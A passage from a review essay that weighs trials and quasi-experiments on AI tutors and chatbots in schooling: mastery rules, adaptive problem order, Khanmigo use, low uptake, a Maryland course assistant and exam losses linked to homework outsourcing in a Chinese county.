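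Other developers worry about students who never ask for help. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites a review which concluded that students often don't ask for help when they need it. A tutor that offers help when a student seems stuck could solve this problem, but it could also interrupt a student who is thinking. Some users of a programming assistant complained that it interrupted their thinking by offering suggestions whenever they stopped typing.

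In a 2026 trial by Rai and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues review, 90 students on an introductory programming course used the same GPT-4o tutor with Socratic hints. The tutor offered some students help unasked and waited for the others to request it. The two groups' gains in computational thinking did not differ significantly. With so few students, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The benefit of helping students who were stuck may also have cancelled out the harm of interrupting those who weren't.

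Walker and colleagues also describe two experiments that delayed the AI's comments on finished work, again with mixed results. The delay made no difference to German students' essays, but adults in an online coding study wrote more complex programs when they had to wait.

### Three right answers in a row

In ordinary practice software, a pupil who gets a question wrong can glance at the solution and move on. A mastery rule prevents this by requiring several right answers in a row. It should also make an AI tutor harder to misuse, because a pupil who gets one answer from the tutor must still solve the next question herself.

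Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a mastery rule and an AI tutor together in 20 schools in Tennessee. By Walker and colleagues' count, the trial included 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8. In one lesson of about 50 minutes, pupils used a mathematics program called NUMI, which offered short videos, two practice exercises and worked solutions. NUMI gave each pupil two settings at random:

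- **AI tutor or no AI.** Without AI, a pupil who made a mistake saw the worked solution. With AI, the tutor took her through the solution step by step after her first mistake, and after some later ones. She could also ask for help with starting a question, and would get a choice between two possible first steps, one of them based on a common error.
- **Mastery rule or free progression.** Under the rule, a pupil had to get three questions right in a row to leave an exercise, and a mistake reset the count. Without it, she could move on after trying at least one question.

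Crossing the settings produces four groups: neither feature, only the rule, only the tutor, and both. The researchers could then see whether the tutor helped more when pupils had to keep going after a mistake, which they couldn't have learned from separate trials of the tutor and the rule.

A week later, pupils took a four-question test in class. Two questions covered the topic they had practised, and two covered a topic that NUMI had given to other pupils in their grade. A feature that improved learning should raise scores only on the practised topic.

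Without AI, the mastery rule made pupils practise more, but with no detectable gain in learning. Pupils under the rule answered 4.6 more questions in the first exercise than those who could move on freely, and the share who got three in a row right was 29 percentage points higher. But they got only 1.2 more questions right, so roughly three-quarters of the additional answers were wrong. Some pupils probably kept guessing until they happened to get three right in a row. A week later, pupils under the rule did no better than those without it.

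The AI tutor slowed pupils down, mainly because a guided solution takes longer than a glance at a finished one. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor answered about three fewer questions in the first exercise than those without it. When they made a mistake, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, and they needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a right answer. But it took them almost three minutes longer. (These figures are less reliable than a comparison of whole groups, because the tutor also changes who makes mistakes and when.)

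Some of this seems to have lasted. Among pupils under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the tutor got the test question on the first practised exercise right, compared with 37.0% of those without it. The tutor made almost no difference to results on the matching question for the unpractised topic, as expected if the gain came from the practice. The gain of about three percentage points is small, but the practice itself had added only about four for pupils with neither feature. The tutor's gain could also be due to chance (p = 0.065), although Walker and colleagues describe it as significant.

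Pupils with the tutor showed no clear gain on the broader measure, which covered both exercises and subtracted each pupil's score on the unpractised topic. One likely reason is that the lesson had a fixed length. These pupils spent longer on the first exercise, so they had less time for the second, and any gain on one may have been offset by a loss on the other. Four questions are also too few to measure a small improvement precisely. NUMI ran slowly on the first days of the trial, which affected the AI version more because it involved more back-and-forth. Results looked better among pupils who waited less.

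The comparison group also had good help. Like the more successful students in Cao's experiment, these pupils saw a full explanation whenever they got something wrong, so a conversation could add less than it would for a pupil with only a textbook. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that the tutor adds value when pupils have a reason to persist after a mistake. The evidence suggests this, but it rests largely on a single test question.

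### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also protect learning by giving students problems at the right level. In a 2026 trial by Chung and colleagues, 770 Taiwanese high-school students took a five-month after-school Python course, all with the same GPT-4o tutor. One group got the practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose the order for the other group. The aim was to keep students challenged but not overwhelmed, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site.

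When students have AI help, scores alone are a weak basis for choosing the right difficulty, because a correct answer may be largely the tutor's work. Chung's system therefore also used students' behaviour, including their exchanges with the tutor. A language model turned this behaviour into signals of how students were getting on, and a reinforcement-learning program used those signals to set the difficulty of the next problem. Suppose two students both write a working loop, but one asked a single precise question about where the loop should stop and the other asked for the code five times. They get the same score, but the first is probably ready for a harder problem and the second needs another loop exercise.

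At the end of the course, students took a handwritten exam in person, without devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. News reports have equated this with six to nine months of additional schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The gain is within the usual range for mathematics practice software. It is impressive because the comparison group had the same tutor and course, so better explanations or extra lessons can't account for it.

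Beginners and students at less selective schools gained most, according to AEI, a US think tank. Several trials of chatbots found the reverse. The difference may be because this system made a decision that weaker students often make badly. Students with the adaptive order spent longer on the work, made more attempts and had better conversations with the tutor, but they did not do more problems or harder ones. Greater engagement may therefore explain the gain, though the researchers didn't randomise engagement, and learning more may itself make the work more engaging.

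The trial doesn't show that the chat signals were necessary. Cognitive tutors chose problems from a running estimate of each student's skills long before language models. A third group whose problems depended only on right and wrong answers would have shown what the chat added. Few other studies can help answer this question. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues coded, only nine estimated what the student knew, used the estimate to decide what to do next, had an explicit teaching strategy and measured an outcome.

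### Students can leave a guarded tutor

A guardrail works only while the student keeps using the tutor. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) reports that some students on a programming course tried to get complete solutions from a tutor designed to give only hints. A student who fails can get one from an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Fischer and colleagues blocked other websites, and the Tennessee pupils worked in class with a teacher present, but Singh and colleagues had to rely on an honour code.

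Strict guardrails on homework could do harm by giving students more reason to get answers elsewhere. A student who needs three right answers in a row before she can stop has more reason to paste each question into ChatGPT than one who can skip a question she finds hard. Adaptive sequencing gives her less reason to do this, but if she does it anyway, the program will choose unsuitable questions because it will be using ChatGPT's answers to judge her level. Strict guardrails are therefore safer in supervised lessons. At home, students need some other reason to do the work themselves, such as an exam without AI that counts for more than the homework.

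The table lists the comparisons that come closest to isolating each feature.

| Feature | Study | Compared with | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints before the answer | Cao and colleagues | Answer and explanation after the first attempt | About 0.3 SD lower |
| Written explanations with AI feedback | *Practice Less, Explain More* | Practice alone | No significant difference |
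| Ten-minute wait for the tutor | Fischer and colleagues | Tutor throughout | 0.21 SD lower (p = 0.066) |
| Access timed by a program | Rotter and colleagues | Chatbot throughout | 0.59 SD higher |
| Access timed by a program | Rotter and colleagues | No chatbot | No significant difference |
| Attempt required before AI help | Singh and colleagues | AI help on request, or none | No significant difference |
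| Help offered unasked | Rai and colleagues | Help on request | No significant difference |
| Mastery rule, without AI | Oreopoulos and colleagues | Free progression, without AI | No detectable gain |
| AI tutor under the mastery rule | Oreopoulos and colleagues | Worked solutions under the same rule | 3 points higher on one practised question (p = 0.065), no clear gain on the broader measure |
| Adaptive order of problems | Chung and colleagues | Fixed order, same tutor | 0.15 SD higher |

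## Do students use AI tutors, and what does the tutor displace?

Guardrails make no difference to a student who never asks the tutor anything. In most trials, researchers or teachers had students use the AI for a set time on a set task. In ordinary schools and universities, students usually decide whether to ask for help, and many don't.

Developers often call their tutors "engaging", which can mean at least that students enjoy the tool, spend time on the work, or think through the material with the tutor. These don't always go together. One pupil might love the chatbot's jokes but do hardly any fractions, while another does forty problems without opening the chat. A third might ask only why she can't add the denominators, and understand fractions much better afterwards. The first pupil would stand out in a satisfaction survey, and the second in a record of minutes spent.

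Enjoyment is weak evidence of learning. The English pupils who studied history texts tended to prefer the chatbot to taking notes, although they remembered less when they used it. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that AI tools can make learning more pleasant while reducing deeper thinking.

### Khanmigo in remedial mathematics

Oreopoulos and Low measured practice time and conversation in their two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils there who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo provided hints and questions but not answers. The other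 grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software without a chatbot.

Pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than other pupils on MAP, the district's standardised test. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.08 SD in the second. The evidence for a gain is fairly good but not overwhelming. The main planned analysis, which measured gains term by term, is just statistically significant, but the combined yearly estimate falls just short.

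These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include pupils who left the remedial sessions because their scores had risen far enough. Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the analysis because excluding them would make the program look worse than it is. For example, if Khan Academy lifted ten extra pupils over the threshold, comparing only those still attending would leave out ten of the program's successes.

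The researchers estimated the effect of a full year of participation by scaling up the average effect of 0.084 SD. Pupils assigned to Khan Academy were in the remedial sessions for about 61% of the second year, and 0.084 divided by 0.61 is roughly 0.14 SD. This assumes that pupils got no further benefit after leaving the program. If they kept benefiting, 0.14 SD is too high.

MAP may also favour Khan Academy, which used pupils' MAP scores to choose their exercises. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which has no such link.

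### What pupils asked Khanmigo

Pupils assigned to Khan Academy practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, and those still in the remedial sessions reached 45 minutes in the second year. This is a lot for educational software, which pupils often barely use when it is optional. Pupils in both groups attended 94% of their sessions, so Khan Academy displaced other remedial mathematics rather than adding to their lessons.

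Pupils used the chat much less. The researchers matched Khanmigo messages with exercise records for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these, 96% sent at least one message, but the median pupil sent none on two-thirds of the days she practised, and used the chat in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

The researchers also sorted the messages by type, mostly with a language model. The examples are their paraphrases.

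| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Only about one message in seven therefore had clear mathematical substance. That share probably understates how much pupils were thinking. A pupil who types "6 x 8" when Khanmigo asks how she got 48 has given the kind of answer the tutor is designed to elicit, and may have thought carefully first. But pupils rarely asked their own questions or explained a step.

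In late January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, a US education news site, that Khanmigo can already tutor a keen student well, but most students don't use it that way. In Oreopoulos and colleagues' mastery experiment in the same district, the tutor instead stepped in when pupils made a mistake.

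### Was it the practice or the tutor?

Oreopoulos and Low attribute most of the gains to practice. They estimate that pupils gained 0.0072 SD per hour on Khan Academy. In an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, Taryn Eames and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classes that used their time most efficiently. Pupils who mastered more skills each week improved more on MAP, but the number of chats made no difference once the researchers adjusted for skills mastered. Pupils had so few real conversations with the tutor that it had little chance to affect their scores.

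The low use is the most convincing of these arguments. The hourly estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.015 SD, so the tutor could still contribute substantially. The comparison of chats and skills could also hide a benefit, because adjusting for skills mastered removes any gain that came from Khanmigo helping pupils master those skills.

The trial had no group with Khan Academy but without Khanmigo, which would have shown whether the tutor added any benefit. According to the subheading of Barshay (2026), *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, the study "found no extra benefits from AI". That is literally true but easy to misread as the result of a direct test of the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low say they can't rule out that Khanmigo contributed something where pupils did use it.

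Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, reads the results more favourably. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he treats 0.14 SD as the main result and thinks 0.06 and 0.08 understate the benefit. He points out that most comparison schools were already using rival software, so the trial measured Khan Academy's benefit over the alternatives. This is a fair point, and it makes a small gain more impressive.

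But he misdescribes where the 0.14 comes from. The researchers got it by scaling up the average for everyone, not by isolating the pupils who stayed in the remedial program for the whole second year, as he writes. They deliberately avoided that comparison because it would no longer have been a fair test of two randomly assigned groups.

Khan accepts that pupils rarely used Khanmigo, and partly blames a design that relied on them to ask. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15% of pupils with access engage with it. In Tennessee, pupils had supervised time to use it, and the 96% includes anyone who clicked even once during the year.

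Khan Academy planned to give all its partner districts a redesigned Khanmigo in summer 2026. The new version offers help during practice without waiting for a question, and it works differently before and after a pupil attempts a problem. The trial ended too early to test it. Pupils were indifferent to the window that opened by itself, which casts some doubt on the redesign, but the redesign changes much more than how help is opened.

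### The five percent problem

Low use was a problem for educational software long before chatbots. In 2024, Laurence Holt named it the "5 percent problem" because the impressive results that companies report often come from the few students, about 5 percent as a rule of thumb, who use a program as much as recommended.

Suppose a district buys a program for 1,000 pupils, and the 50 who use it as recommended finish the year 0.3 SD ahead of similar classmates. Even if the program caused that whole lead, the average gain across all 1,000 would be 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 SD, which is too small to notice. And the program probably caused only part of the lead, because pupils who do all their recommended practice tend to be more motivated, or to have more organised teachers and parents.

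*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) reports on a Utah evaluation of Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud. The evaluation covered 8,036 children at risk of falling behind in reading. Those who used Amira did better than a similar group who didn't, but only 249 children, or 3%, used it for the recommended time, a smaller share than the rule of thumb.

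Setting time aside doesn't always solve the problem. Jacobson also describes a Stanford study in which pupils were supposed to spend two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI tutor. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos and Low report that when human tutors encouraged the pupils, use went up but achievement didn't. The Tennessee sessions, held daily with a teacher and a small group, produced far more practice but still not much conversation.

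### Goblins in Arizona

More pupils used Goblins, a mathematics practice program available to about 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils through them by text, speech or virtual whiteboard. Barshay reports that half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year.

Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who studied the program, thinks pupils liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher. The tutor also worked in Spanish and six other languages, which may be why it reached some pupils who were still learning English. Teachers' control over the assignments probably also increased use, since pupils are more likely to do problems their teacher has set. But two problems a week is a low standard for use. Only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week, which is a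 more usual recommendation, so by that measure it had the five percent problem too.

Pupils who did at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who did fewer or none. This was not a randomised trial, so it doesn't show that Goblins caused the difference. Some teachers gave it to the whole class, some only to struggling pupils, and others never used it, so the pupils who did more problems may have differed in both motivation and teaching.

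The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. The company estimates that two problems take about five minutes, which adds up to roughly three hours over a school year. A gain of 0.11 SD in three hours would be about five times the hourly gain on Khan Academy in Tennessee. Many of the Arizona pupils did more than the minimum, which would explain some of the difference, but prior motivation could easily explain much of the rest.

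Goblins nevertheless presents the result on its website as the effect of doing two problems a week, and reports it as about 0.24 SD "of growth". That is more than twice the figure Barshay reports, perhaps because the company divides by the standard deviation of pupils' progress rather than that of their scores.

Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, has been more careful. It hopes to fund a randomised trial, and in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) it promises to publish a summary of every AI evaluation it commissioned that year, including those with disappointing results.

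### A course assistant at the University of Maryland

Liu also led a randomised trial at his own university, with much worse results. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). A different team ran the test of GPT-5 on fraction problems. The university's provost, a co-author of the paper, had asked for a test before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

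The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used retrieval-augmented generation. When a student asks a question, the software searches the course materials the instructor selected, then gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. This should keep the answers close to what the course teaches.

Instructors could choose between a tutor mode, which guided students towards an answer, and a direct mode, which gave them the answer. Direct mode was the default, and only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of term. Most students therefore had something closer to a general-purpose chatbot with access to the course notes than to an LLM tutor.

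The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would get the assistant. The table shows the estimated effects of having it, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Final grade, all courses | −0.29 (P < 0.10) |
| Final grade, sections of the same course | −0.37 |
| Views of course web pages, same course | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course site, same course | −0.51 |
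| Participation in online activities, same course | −0.90 |

Participation here means taking quizzes, submitting assignments and replying in discussions. The effect on homework scores was either negative or indistinguishable from zero, even though AI usually improves the work students do with its help.

These are very large effects for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses, around exam dates. If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, the loss of 0.29 SD across all courses would mean that users lost an average of about 1.9 SD (0.29 / 0.15). That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the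 3rd, which isn't believable for so little use.

Bartanen, an education professor, concludes that one could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds alone. He is right that talking to the assistant is not a credible cause of the findings, but offering it, which is what the researchers randomised, could still have caused them. Students may have taken its presence as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework, or instructors may have changed how they taught. The blogger L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, reports that grades were lower even among students who never opened the assistant, as they would have to be if either explanation were right. But chance differences between the instructors would produce the same pattern.

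Such differences are a serious concern because the researchers randomised only 30 instructors. Suppose two instructors teach the same statistics course, and one marks more strictly. If the stricter one gets the assistant, her students will have lower grades even if the assistant has no effect. These differences would mostly cancel out across hundreds of instructors, but they may not with 15 in each group. Adding students to each class wouldn't help much, because they would have the same instructor.

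Final grades also make this problem worse. Each instructor sets and marks her own assessments, and a grade usually combines exams with coursework that students can do with AI, so it doesn't show what they can do unassisted. Recorded participation depends on the instructor too, since students can't take quizzes she hasn't set. If participation counts towards the grade, lower participation will reduce grades even when students have learned just as much. A shared exam in each matched course, taken without AI and marked by someone who didn't know which students had the assistant, would have been much better evidence.

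The researchers have made their abstract slightly more cautious. In the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, they gave only the larger grade effect and suggested that an AI tutor "may displace" existing learning activities. In the revised version, they add the weaker result for all courses and write that a tutor "may reduce" engagement with those activities.

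The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, those whose parents didn't go to college, as for other students. If the difference is real, it is a strong reason not to introduce such a tool casually. But the estimate comes from splitting a trial that already had too few instructors into subgroups, and the researchers found little evidence of other differences between groups. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, which tested a similar assistant in a marketing course, found neither harm nor benefit.

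### What students stopped doing

About 74% of requests from the Maryland students who used the assistant were for facts, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The largest category includes both requests to explain an idea and requests to do homework, so it doesn't show how much thinking students handed over. The small share of feedback requests is more informative, because it means students rarely used the assistant to check and improve their own attempts.

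An AI tutor could displace reading, practice or contact with teachers. Some of this would be harmless, such as when a student asks the assistant for a deadline instead of opening the course page. But with so few users, such questions can't explain much of the fall in activity at Maryland.

In the Berlin experiment by Fischer and colleagues, students with a tutor learned more without reading less, though they couldn't leave early.

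The most direct evidence of displacement comes from Maryland's surveys, in which students who had used the assistant were more likely than classmates who hadn't to say that they asked their instructor fewer questions about the course and sent fewer messages. These students chose to use it, so they may already have preferred not to ask an instructor. But if the assistant did replace those questions, instructors may have lost a way to notice what the class hasn't understood, since they can learn this from a few emails about the same proof. The assistant gave instructors some information about what students were asking, which could make up for part of this loss if they read it and changed their teaching.

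## What happens over months and years of everyday use?

Schools struggle to get students to talk to AI tutors, but students have taken up ordinary chatbots without encouragement. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, points out that these chatbots don't have a five percent problem. In one Chinese county, about 80% of secondary pupils started using generative AI within three years.

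Researchers can't easily test years of everyday use in a randomised trial, because they would have to keep half the students away from free apps for that long. Most of the long-run evidence therefore comes from quasi-experiments. It covers chatbots that students choose and use at home, so it is a poor guide to the effects of years of supervised lessons with a guarded tutor.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

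Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled in these grades in one county. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. The researchers combined the answers with up to 30 months of scores from closed-book monthly exams in seven to nine subjects. For 18,345 pupils, they also had weekly homework scores and the time each assignment took, measured from when the pupil collected it on a homework platform to when they submitted it.

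Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead if, say, stronger pupils were quicker to try AI. The researchers instead used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose pupils who start using AI in October average 100 in September and 85 the following March, while pupils who never use it go from 98 to 101. The users fell by 15 points and the others rose by 3, so the estimated effect is −18 points, and the users' 2-point head start doesn't affect it.

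Pupils started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared each month's starters separately with pupils who still hadn't used it by June 2025. They then averaged the results across these groups for each month since starting. If they had compared new users with pupils who started a year earlier, the earlier users' losses would have distorted the result.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without AI, the users' average exam score would have changed by as much as the non-users' did. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' scores moved together beforehand. In this county they did, and the averages differed by only about 0.2%.

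The table shows the estimated effects. The researchers rescaled scores so that 100 is the average for pupils not yet using AI. If that average was 70 marks, a 20% fall is 14 marks.

| Outcome | Average over all users so far | Full effect | Time to reach full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +11% | +18% | About six months |
| Time per assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes (30%) | About six months |
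| Monthly exams | −13% | −20% | About six months |
| High-school entrance exam | −7% | −24% | About two years |
| College entrance exam | −7% | −18% | About two years |

The 24% fall in performance on the high-school entrance exam applies only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years, although Riley describes it as a fall in overall performance. Most users had started much more recently.

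Strömberg and colleagues attribute the slower decline to what the exams cover. Monthly exams test recent lessons and often resemble the homework, while entrance exams draw on several years of work, and recent users had done much of that work before they had AI. This is plausible, but pupils take each entrance exam only once, so the two-year figures come from different pupils than the six-month figures. Pupils who started early tended to have higher marks, and high achievers lost more from AI. Some of the apparent growth in the loss may therefore reflect which pupils started early rather than longer use.

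### How large is a 20% fall?

Strömberg and colleagues report that the 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 SD, which would be an exceptionally large effect in education research. They averaged each pupil's scores across subjects, then divided the fall by the standard deviation of those averages (20 / 14.7 = 1.4).

Pupils' averages across subjects vary less than their scores in a single subject. A pupil with 130 in mathematics and 70 in history has the same average as one with 70 and 130. In this county, the averages had about half the spread of scores in a typical subject. But AI lowered scores in every subject, so its effect didn't cancel out in the average. A similar loss in points is therefore roughly twice as large when measured in standard deviations of the average.

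| Monthly exam | Loss | SD | Loss in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all subjects | 20 | 14.7 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics | 22 | 26.2 | 0.84 |
| English | 17 | 24.6 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 9 | 20.6 | 0.44 |

The single-subject figures are the ones to compare with most other studies, and they are still very large. Gabriel Demombynes notes in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* that the gain from AI tutoring in Nigeria, 0.31 SD, was less than a quarter of the Chinese loss. For English alone, the gain was 0.24 SD and the loss was 0.69 SD, about three times as large.

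Strömberg and colleagues also call their result comparable to the 17% loss in the Turkish high-school trial. The percentages are similar, but measured in standard deviations, the Chinese loss in mathematics is about four times the Turkish loss of about 0.2 SD.

### Who lost most?

Scores fell most in the social sciences, by 27% on average, with the largest drops in politics and geography. Most experiments on AI and learning have tested mathematics, programming or languages, so they may have missed the subjects most at risk.

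Younger pupils lost more than older ones (24% in lower secondary school and 17% in upper secondary), and boys slightly more than girls (22% and 18%). Boys reported spending more hours with AI, which accounts for most of that difference. Pupils who used AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the loss, although pupils who were already slipping may also have turned to it more.

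Pupils in the top third by initial score lost 24%, compared with 16% for those in the bottom third. This is somewhat surprising, because weaker students gained least from AI in several experiments. Perhaps the strongest pupils had been learning more from their homework, so they lost more by not doing it.

### Homework in 45 minutes

Pupils without AI almost always spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment. Strömberg and colleagues classify AI users who spent less as outsourcing their homework. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% fell into this group, and 50% took under 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing. These pupils had very high homework scores and very low exam scores. The researchers didn't see anyone copy an answer, but it is hard to think of another explanation for that combination.

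Students who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent as long. Their exam scores before they started using AI were about average, so they weren't simply stronger students. This fits the distinction that Contractor and Reyes, among others, draw between AI that complements a student's work and AI that replaces it.

According to an earlier version of Riley's essay, *the 50 percent problem*, the Google researcher Blake Richards argued that AI users do as well as other pupils or better "if you control for how long students spend studying". Riley objects that controlling for study time removes the main finding. He is right about the overall effect, because the lost study time is part of what AI did to these pupils. But Richards's comparison helps to show how the learning loss came about, and suggests that using AI doesn't inevitably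 prevent learning.

It doesn't show that making pupils work for longer would solve the problem. Those who kept working may have had stricter parents or had a better idea of how to learn with a chatbot. Very long sessions also became rare. Strömberg told Riley that only 20 AI users ever averaged 75 minutes or more, and each did so in only one month.

The lost homework time also seems too small to explain the whole fall in exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. They suggest three possible reasons for the size of the fall: homework teaches more per hour than other study, pupils also outsourced smaller tasks, and pupils who skip the practice get less out of the next lesson. All three are reasonable, but the study didn't test them.

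### Did AI cause the fall?

The starting dates are a weakness, because pupils had to recall them, sometimes years later. Teachers told them to check when they had registered with each app, but the researchers couldn't tell who did. They argue that if pupils had dated their first use too late, scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, which didn't happen. If pupils gave the date they registered but only used the app seriously later, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it did, but its final size would be about right. But a pupil who remembered her marks dropping in November might also have guessed that she started using AI in October, which would make the drop seem to follow her first use more closely than it did.

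By June 2025 only about a fifth of pupils said they had never used AI. These pupils may also have been unusual in ways that affected their later progress, although their initial scores, family incomes and home backgrounds were similar to those of users. Some pupils who reported no use may have been hiding it, which would make the estimated loss too small.

Strömberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a larger comparison group that included pupils who hadn't started yet. Their reported estimates and standard errors match the originals to two decimal places for every outcome. This is very unlikely if the comparison group had changed, so the check may not have worked as intended.

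Something else may also have happened to pupils around the time they started using AI. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to find work elsewhere, and who might then both turn to AI and do worse at school. Getting a first smartphone could have a similar effect, if the pupil also spends her evenings on games. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events should also have lowered the scores of pupils without AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used it. But only five non-users' scores ever fell by more than 20% within six months. Demombynes accepts that other events can't explain the whole result, and thinks their role was probably very minor.

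Two further checks support the researchers' conclusion. On countywide exams, which had the same questions in every school, the loss was about 23%, so the result doesn't depend on how individual teachers set their exams. The scores of students who didn't use AI didn't change noticeably as more of their classmates took it up.

Yet some features of the data are odd. Among thousands of teenagers, illness or family trouble would probably cause more than five falls of that size. The averaged scores also vary surprisingly little. With seven to nine equally weighted subjects, so small a spread implies an average correlation of only about 0.15 between scores in different subjects, although pupils who do well in one subject usually do well in others. Exams that varied in difficulty between schools and months could explain some of this. Other researchers should check for errors, although these oddities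 don't show that the data are wrong.

AI probably lowered exam scores in this county, since it is hard to see what else would raise homework scores, cut homework time and lower exam scores in the months after a pupil started using AI. The size of the loss is much less certain.

### The loss shrank, but more pupils used AI

The estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. The researchers found a similar decline when they followed only the pupils who had started in October 2022, so differences between earlier and later starters don't fully explain it. They suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting, but the chatbots also improved over this period, and the study can't separate these explanations.

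The county as a whole still did worse over time, because many more pupils were using AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the average score of all pupils, including non-users, by 3.4% over the first two school years and 9.9% by June 2025.

### Word problems and graphs

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, didn't rely on anyone's memory or honesty. They analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, the online mathematics program, covering 2015 to 2025. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but for a graph problem she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over. (AI agents that can operate a browser are making this difference smaller.)

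This is also a difference-in-differences study, but it compares word problems with graph problems instead of comparing two groups of students. If students were using AI to avoid work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. The table shows the change over the following eleven quarters, or nearly three years.

| Students | Time on word problems, relative to graph problems |
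|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

The trends weren't quite parallel before ChatGPT, because high-school and college students were gradually getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems. But that drift was in the opposite direction to the fall, so it can't have caused it. Adjusting for the drift increased the estimated falls to 37% and 36%.

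They also had 12.2 million response times from a placement test that more than 400 US colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. When nobody supervised the test, students' time on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems. It didn't change when the test was supervised (proctored), so students hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised placement tests. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% fall would take a student from a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 53%.

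This estimate is much less certain than the one for the fall in time spent. The 95% interval runs from a 2% to a 44% reduction in the odds, and one of the researchers' alternative significance tests gives a p-value of 0.056.

In unsupervised tests, by contrast, the odds of a right answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain both this rise and the fall under supervision, but the two changes could have different causes. Students using AI during the unsupervised tests would explain the rise. The fall might reflect, for example, disrupted schooling during the pandemic, if that hurt students' performance on word problems more than on graphs. The records for these questions begin only in mid-2020, so there is little data from before ChatGPT to show whether performance was already declining.

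Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the findings are hardly good publicity for it.

### What each study can rule out

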